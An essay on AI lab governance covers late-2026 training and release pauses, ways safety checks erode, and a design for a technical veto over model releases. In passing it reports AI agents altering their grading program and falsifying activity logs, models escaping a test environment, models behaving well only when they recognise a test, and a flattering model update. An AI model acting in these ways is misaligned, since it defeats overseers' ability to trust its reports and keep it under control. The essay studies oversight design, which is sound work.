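OpenAI did not say in its announcements who cleared Astra, and it did not mention any internal objection. Under the company's published rules, the decision belonged to the chief executive or a delegate. Technical staff had a great deal of influence because they supplied the test results that triggered the slowdown. But they could not have forced the pause if executives had read the results differently, or extended it when executives decided that the safeguards were ready.

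### Anthropic's delays in late 2026

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced or disclosed three delays, which news reports sometimes conflated. They affected general releases, employees' use of one frontier model, and the training of its next generation of models.

The headline *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) refers to the pause in general releases. CyberScoop described a six-week delay to a model's release and limits on staff use. But *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the six weeks apply to training. The distinction matters because a pause in general release leaves a model available inside the company, while delaying training means the new model does not yet exist for anyone to misuse or steal.

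Dario Amodei said the training delay was a precaution and that no safety or security incident had prompted it. He said Anthropic would use the time to protect its models' weights from theft and improve the models' alignment. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models.

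The announcement came six days after Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI feared their strongest models were unsafe to release. The decision belonged to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Staff may well have influenced it, but nothing published shows that they could have forced it.

Despite the training delay, Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened that morning, Nolan reported. One morning's trading is weak evidence, particularly because Amodei's essay also contained other news, but it suggests that executives may sometimes overestimate the commercial cost of waiting.

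January 2027 could provide a better test. Amodei wrote that the company might extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by then. If the safety teams wanted more time and executives began training anyway, that would show much more clearly how much the staff's advice counts. Outsiders would learn of the disagreement only if the company or an employee disclosed it.

Anthropic is also testing a 14-day waiting period before it uses a new frontier model to help develop the next one. Amodei, its chief executive, wants regulation to require all companies to wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more powerful model this way. Competition may explain why Anthropic chose a shorter wait for itself.

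### How a check can fail without an override

The people in charge launched the April 2025 update despite hearing the testers' doubts. More often, a check fails before executives have to reject advice.

The simplest way to weaken a release check is to leave too little time for it. After the GPT-4o launch, OpenAI committed to allowing more time for testing. Less than a year later, as the launch of o3 approached, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's testers had recently been given only a few days to check new models. Storyboard18's *OpenAI scales back AI safety testing* relays the story, which relied on eight people familiar with the matter. If they were right, the company had repeated the problem it had promised to fix. Testers with so little time may raise no objection because they have not yet found the flaw.

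A company can also change the threshold that triggers the check. Anthropic's original policy automatically required stricter safety standards once a model could copy itself and adapt without human help. In October 2024 the company changed the policy so that reaching this threshold leads only to further evaluation, because it no longer thought that such abilities required the stricter standards at the level it had first considered. It also lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six. The same revision added a threshold for models that speed up AI research, so it did not only loosen the policy. Companies should correct thresholds that turn out to be wrong, but it can be hard to tell a correction from a convenient excuse, especially when the company that benefits from the change also judges the evidence for it.

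Reorganising a team can weaken a check even if every employee stays. In 2024, before the dispute over Preparedness, OpenAI distributed the work of Leike's Superalignment team among other parts of the company. A warning that once went to one team leader may now have to pass through several managers, each responsible for only part of the problem. If the rules give a power to a named team, someone also has to decide who takes over that power when the team is disbanded.

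Sometimes the company decides that a product does not need the check. In 2025 OpenAI released a model that one critic considered a successor to an earlier one and expected businesses to use widely. When CyberScoop asked OpenAI to clarify its policies, the company pointed to a passage limiting its framework to releases with a plausible chance of reaching a dangerous capability that existing safeguards do not already cover. This is a sensible way to save testers' time, but someone has to judge what is plausible before the full tests are run. The claim that Murati disputed under oath was a cruder version of the same kind of exemption, since a model said to need no review would never have reached the people who could object to it. The flattering update would also have escaped a veto limited to catastrophic capabilities, because its danger lay in how the model responded to people who trusted it.

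Harm can also occur before the release check, as it did at Hugging Face. For models at least as capable as Sol, OpenAI now requires its new monitoring during all reinforcement learning and during evaluations that use tools. For Astra, it extended the requirement to every use of the model with tools. An employee watching the monitoring may be able to stop an attack months before anyone schedules a launch meeting.

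## How a technical veto could be built at an AI lab

A company could give its testers a binding veto and still leave them too little time to use it, exempt a model from review, or break up their team. The rules for the veto would have to prevent these moves, and each rule would involve a trade-off.

OpenAI has proposed a binding veto, although it covers training runs and belongs to senior leaders. Under the guidelines it published in September 2026, the people in charge of a large reinforcement learning run first write a safety case. Another employee then looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk separately, and writes a dissent report, which the training team must answer. The safety case next goes to the head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run, according to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. OpenAI was still implementing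 these rules when it published them. A company could use the same steps before a release and give the vetoes to technical staff.

### One officer, a panel or any member

A company could give the veto to one officer, to a panel that votes, or to each panel member individually. Suppose reviewers judge independently, and each objects to 80% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, the rates from the earlier invented example. The table shows the results for 10 unsafe models and 90 safe ones.

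| Who can block a release | Unsafe models stopped | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One officer | 8 | 9 |
| Any two of three reviewers | 9.0 | 2.5 |
| Any one of three reviewers | 9.9 | 24.4 |

A majority vote of three does better than a single officer on both counts, because one reviewer's mistake no longer decides the outcome. This advantage shrinks if all three rely on the same test report. Voting also gives each reviewer equal weight, so two who know little biology could outvote the biologist who understands the flaw.

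A company could combine the two kinds of panel by letting any member stop a release for a few days and requiring a majority to stop it for longer. The biologist would then have time to convince at least one colleague.

Jonas Schuett, who studies AI governance, has suggested that AI companies adopt the "three lines of defence" that banks use. Research and product teams manage the risks of their own work, risk specialists advise and challenge them, and internal auditors check both groups and report to the board. The veto would fit best with the risk specialists, because auditors who held it would later have to audit their own decisions. However, a company could adopt this model without giving the specialists the power to stop a release.

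### Release, internal use or training

A veto over releases alone is the easiest to run because releases are few, but it comes late. Rosenbacke and colleagues would let their independent supervisor stop training runs above a stated amount of computing power, releases of models above a stated capability level, and AI agents operating outside a sandbox.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) lists more points at which a company should at least briefly test a model. These include each doubling of the effective computing power used in training. The company should also test the model before giving new teams access to it, giving it new tools or letting it run significant internal operations. The company goes ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable. METR wrote the document as an example of how to meet European and Californian requirements and does not believe that following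 it would reduce risks to acceptable levels. It leaves each company to justify its own choice of test points.

A veto at each of these points would catch problems early, but the holders would have to rule on models constantly and might start approving them by habit. They could instead review a few large steps and rely on automated tests for the rest, stepping in when a result looks wrong.

The wording of the rules also affects what a veto can block. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers internal models only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model gets around human oversight. A veto with the same scope could not stop employees from using a model that was unsafe for another reason.

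Blocking a model may also not be enough if the company has already used it to write or grade training data for the next one. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reports that OpenAI's guidelines call for a way to trace all such uses of a misaligned model. Whoever blocks the first model could then ask engineers to remove its influence from the second.

### What counts as a good reason

A fixed limit makes a decision to block a release easy to defend because anyone can repeat the test. In METR's example, a model reaches one cyberattack tier if, half of the time, it can solve problems that would take a typical human expert eight hours. But such a limit covers only dangers that someone foresaw, and a launch team can train or retest a model until it falls just short.

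A safety case lets the veto-holder block a release for a broader reason, that the argument for going ahead has failed. The launch team then has to show that the model is safe enough, rather than the veto-holder having to prove that it is dangerous. Under OpenAI's guidelines, a discovery that could invalidate a safety case, such as a new security hole, immediately triggers a plan to pause all affected training.

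It is hard to say when a safety case for an advanced AI model is good enough. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they will be difficult to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, doubts that the method can work for advanced AI until researchers solve some basic scientific problems. Engineers start a safety case by separating the system from its surroundings, but a model that escapes its sandbox crosses that boundary. They also usually consider harm from intended use in specified conditions, while an AI company has to consider attackers as well.

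A safety case covers only one deployment setting, so approval to release a model to a few hundred security firms should expire when the company wants to open the model to everyone.

One compromise is to tie the length of a block to the strength of the evidence. If a model fails a test that the company agreed on in advance, the block lasts until engineers fix the problem. If a tester has only an unexplained result or a strong suspicion, the block lasts a week or two while people investigate. Under this rule, testers could have held back OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update for a week or two because it "felt" slightly off.

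### Silence and deadlines

If a release goes ahead when reviewers don't respond, the launch team benefits when they run out of time, but if it requires their approval, they can block it by doing nothing, without giving a reason. Under OpenAI's training guidelines, a run pauses automatically when nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within the time limit. This works well for an alert, which someone can acknowledge in minutes, but a release review may take weeks.

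A company could require reviewers to sign off before a model is released but give them a deadline, say ten working days after they receive the complete evidence. If the launch team changes the model or adds a large report on the ninth day, the reviewers get more time. If they still miss the deadline, the board decides whether to release the model, so reviewers can't block it indefinitely by not responding.

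Rosenbacke and colleagues would have companies publish how long each new generation of models took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. Companies would also publish, in advance, which checks must be complete before the next step. The supervisor would time both the building and the checking, since a company could record the build as starting later than it did or declare the review finished before it was.

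A block also needs an end date. Zvi's red button would halt work "until due consideration can be given", but someone would have to decide when that had happened. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a short emergency stop that only an independent body could extend, with a fast right of appeal. They leave the length of the stop and the evidence it requires for later. The launch team can wait out a block that lapses automatically, and a veto holder who can renew a block without new evidence can make a short stop permanent. Allowing renewal only while a named test or repair is unfinished would avoid both problems.

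### Overrides and the written record

The company also has to decide who, if anyone, can overrule a block, and what that person must write down. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose recording who supplied the evidence, who objected and what they said, who decided, whether the company could still undo the decision, and the outcome. The decision-maker would complete everything except the outcome before acting. If the company records an objection only after the launch, the record shows that someone raised it but not that it could have changed anything.

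Two OpenAI employees emailed top executives about weak security months before the company's models escaped their test environment. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times investigation reprinted by The Straits Times, reports that executives told them testing had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. A rule requiring a written answer would not have forced the executives to fix anything, but one of them would have had to sign a reason for continuing, and the board could have read it before the break-in.

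Rosenbacke and colleagues would judge decision-makers on their process rather than the outcome. Someone who disclosed the evidence, admitted the uncertainty and answered the warning could defend a reasonable decision that turned out badly. They also want a record of the supervisor's decisions not to act. Recording decisions not to veto a release would likewise make it harder for veto holders to avoid trouble by never objecting.

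They also want every company to publish a map of who holds each power, who can override it and which body hears about the override. They would start with this step because a company can take it alone without slowing down. They admit that such a map also shows outsiders whom to pressure.

### Who appoints and pays the holder

The chief executive knows the candidates best but has a reason to choose someone agreeable. Directors have less reason to do so, though they may have to rely on executives for a shortlist. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose paying supervisors from a fund run by an outside body and financed by all the participating companies. They test independence by asking who can dismiss the supervisor and who pays the supervisor's pension. They also recommend fixed terms and a waiting period before anyone moves between the supervisor's team and the company's payroll.

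A company could do some of this for an employee. The board could appoint the veto holder for three years, set their salary and bonus, and require a board vote to dismiss them early. It would also have to cover penalties smaller than dismissal, since even after Congress banned interference, Boeing's managers could still influence the pay of the employees who approved its aircraft. OpenAI's guidelines use pay and promotion to make the leaders who run training care about safety, by including safety cases and incident response in their performance reviews. This does not protect the people who disagree with those leaders.

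Company shares create a conflict of interest even if nobody pressures the holder. Someone with $4 million in shares would lose $200,000 if a delay cut the price by 5%. An unsafe release could cost them much more, but only if the harm happened, became public and hurt the company.

The simplest solution is to pay the veto holder in cash, like the mortgage risk managers in Berg's study, and require them to sell any existing shares before taking the post. That may be expensive for the company, and employees of a private company may have no easy way to sell. The company could instead bar the veto holder from selling for several years, so that a brief fall in the share price matters less. But the veto holder would still have no financial reason to prevent harm that fell entirely on outsiders. At the very least, the company could publish how many shares the veto holder owns and ban them from trading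 during a review, because someone who is about to block a launch knows something other investors do not.

### Retaliation

In October 2026, three safety and alignment employees wrote to OpenAI's oversight bodies, the week after the company fired them. One had helped lead its safety case programme, and the other two had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni said the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns and work with outside experts in previously normal ways. They also denied being the source of a press leak.

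OpenAI defended the dismissals by alleging a "breach of trust" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). It responded to the letter with an internal memo and a public statement (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Neither account shows that OpenAI fired the three for trying to stop a release. But the firings may make other employees more cautious even if the company had a good reason, particularly if those employees do not know which conduct was unacceptable.

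A veto-holder would need written rules on which outsiders they may consult and what they may share. The company could also promise not to dismiss or demote the holder during a block or for a year afterwards unless someone outside management investigates and the board then agrees. The same protection should cover the testers who supply the evidence, because if the company could easily fire them, the veto-holder might soon have no evidence on which to base an objection.

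No rule protecting veto-holders would stop every form of punishment, and complete immunity would be a mistake, since a veto-holder might leak secrets or invent a test result. The company could dismiss that person, but doing so should not lift the block. A deputy the board had already chosen would take over the decision.

### Testing the stop

OpenAI says it can stop a model's output in its research systems within 35 seconds of an instruction, 日本時事新聞 reports. If monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, the work stops automatically. These safeguards are useful and measurable, but in other cases someone still has to give the instruction. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alerts, people could take about 50 times as long to decide as the system takes to stop.

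A test of a veto has to include the people involved in using it. Once or twice a year, an outside observer could plant a known flaw in a model that is approaching release and tell only a few directors. The observer would then see whether testers found the flaw, whether the panel blocked the model, how long the process took and whether anybody tried to talk the panel out of it. The launch team would lose a few days each time. A planted flaw is probably easier to find than a real one, so passing the test would show that the procedure worked but not that testers would notice a new kind of danger.

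Until the first such test, the company could publish the admission that Rosenbacke and colleagues ask for, that nobody has yet tried the veto.

### When AI models write or check the evidence

If a lab uses AI models to run tests, grade answers and draft reports, a veto-holder may be relying on models similar to the one under review. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that "one model checking one model is one witness". They point out that in July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's tests altered the program grading them and falsified their own activity logs.

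The first precaution is to keep the original records out of the model's reach. OpenAI's guidelines require the company to store agents' interactions in a form that nobody can alter. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that the monitoring system, rather than the agent, write the log.

The veto-holder can then check some of the work by hand. Suppose an AI grader has marked 20,000 answers as safe, and a person reads 300 at random and finds no dangerous ones. The person can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the answers are dangerous. But 1% of 20,000 is 200 answers, so a sample of this size could easily miss a rare failure. People should also read the answers that a different model marks as suspicious.

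If a model behaved well only because it recognised the test, reading more of its answers won't show how it behaves elsewhere. OpenAI's guidelines tell researchers to look for this problem. A veto-holder who suspects it needs the right to ask for a different test and to block the release until someone has run it.

### Small companies

A company with 30 employees cannot easily find three people who understand a model and did not help build it. Its founders may also control the board, which would let them override a veto that only the board can override. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of oversight more easily than small ones. They suggest scaling the rules to a model's capability and having several small developers share supervisory services.

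Such a company could authorize one employee to delay a release for a week, and it could pay for a shared outside reviewer who can extend the delay. The reviewer would know the model less well than the employee and might be busy when the company needed an answer. If the company's models are far less capable than others already available, it may not need a standing veto. But if it plans to publish a powerful model's weights, it needs the check before the upload, however few people it employs.

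### A block four days before a launch

Suppose a company plans to launch a model and run it on its own computers. A panel of a biologist, a security engineer and an alignment researcher can block the launch by majority vote if a safeguard against a listed danger fails and nobody can show that the failure is harmless.

On Monday the biologist learns that the model answered 6 of 40 reworded test questions about a dangerous biological procedure. The classifiers should have blocked all 40. The answers may be too vague to help anyone, but the outside laboratory that can judge this needs ten days. The biologist and the engineer vote to block the launch, and the alignment researcher votes against blocking it.

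The panel states in writing that the block will end if the laboratory finds the answers harmless or if a repaired classifier stops all 200 questions in a new test. The block lasts 14 days, and the panel can renew it while either test is unfinished. The chief executive thinks this is a false alarm and seeks an override, because a two-week delay would cost the company $30 million and hospitals are waiting for the model.

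**Under an absolute veto**, nobody can override the panel's refusal. The chief executive can pay the laboratory to work faster or try to change one panel member's mind, but the model isn't released on Friday. If the laboratory clears the answers, the launch is about two weeks late. If it doesn't, engineers repair the classifier before the launch. The difficult case is when the laboratory's report is unclear and the classifier stops 199 of the 200 questions. Two members could keep refusing, and nobody could settle the dispute without changing the panel or its rules.

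**If only the board can override**, the chief executive asks for a meeting on Tuesday. The directors receive the panel's statement unedited and hear both sides on Thursday. They may not understand the biology, but they can ask why the launch can't be delayed ten days when the model took months to build. They could refuse the override, grant it, or allow a launch on Friday with the model blocked from answering any biology questions. The result depends on whether the directors are willing to disagree with the chief executive at short notice.

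**If the chief executive can override the panel but must do so publicly**, the launch can go ahead on Friday. The chief executive signs a statement saying that the panel objected because of a biological risk, that a laboratory result is still due, and why the company is going ahead anyway. NASA's administrator did much the same before the STS-121 shuttle flight. The public version has to leave out the reworded questions, and even a summary shows attackers where to look. Some chief executives would wait ten days rather than sign. If this one signs and the laboratory then finds the answers dangerous, the company would have to switch off a model that the public has had for six days.

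To compare the three rules, imagine 100 blocks like this one, 20 over real dangers and 80 over false alarms. Suppose the board would override 2 of the justified blocks and 40 of the mistaken ones, while the chief executive, who is under more pressure to launch, would override 8 of the justified blocks and 56 of the mistaken ones.

| | Absolute veto | Only the board can override | Chief executive can override but must publish |
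|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models released | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Safe models delayed | 80 | 40 | 24 |
| Cost of those delays | $2.4 billion | $1.2 billion | $720 million |

By the earlier formula for weighing harm against delay, the absolute veto is the best of the three options if releasing a dangerous model does more than $600 million of harm on average. The board override is best if the average harm is between $80 million and $600 million. Suppose the worst outcome is a $200 billion disaster. If one dangerous release in 1,000 led to it, the average harm would be $200 million, and the board override would be best. If one in 100 did, the average would be $2 billion, and the absolute veto would be best.

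The invented override rates matter as much as the size of the disaster. If the directors always followed the chief executive, they would release the same 8 dangerous models, but without the public explanation. A company could replace these guesses with its own figures by letting the laboratory finish its work after every override and recording whether the panel was right.
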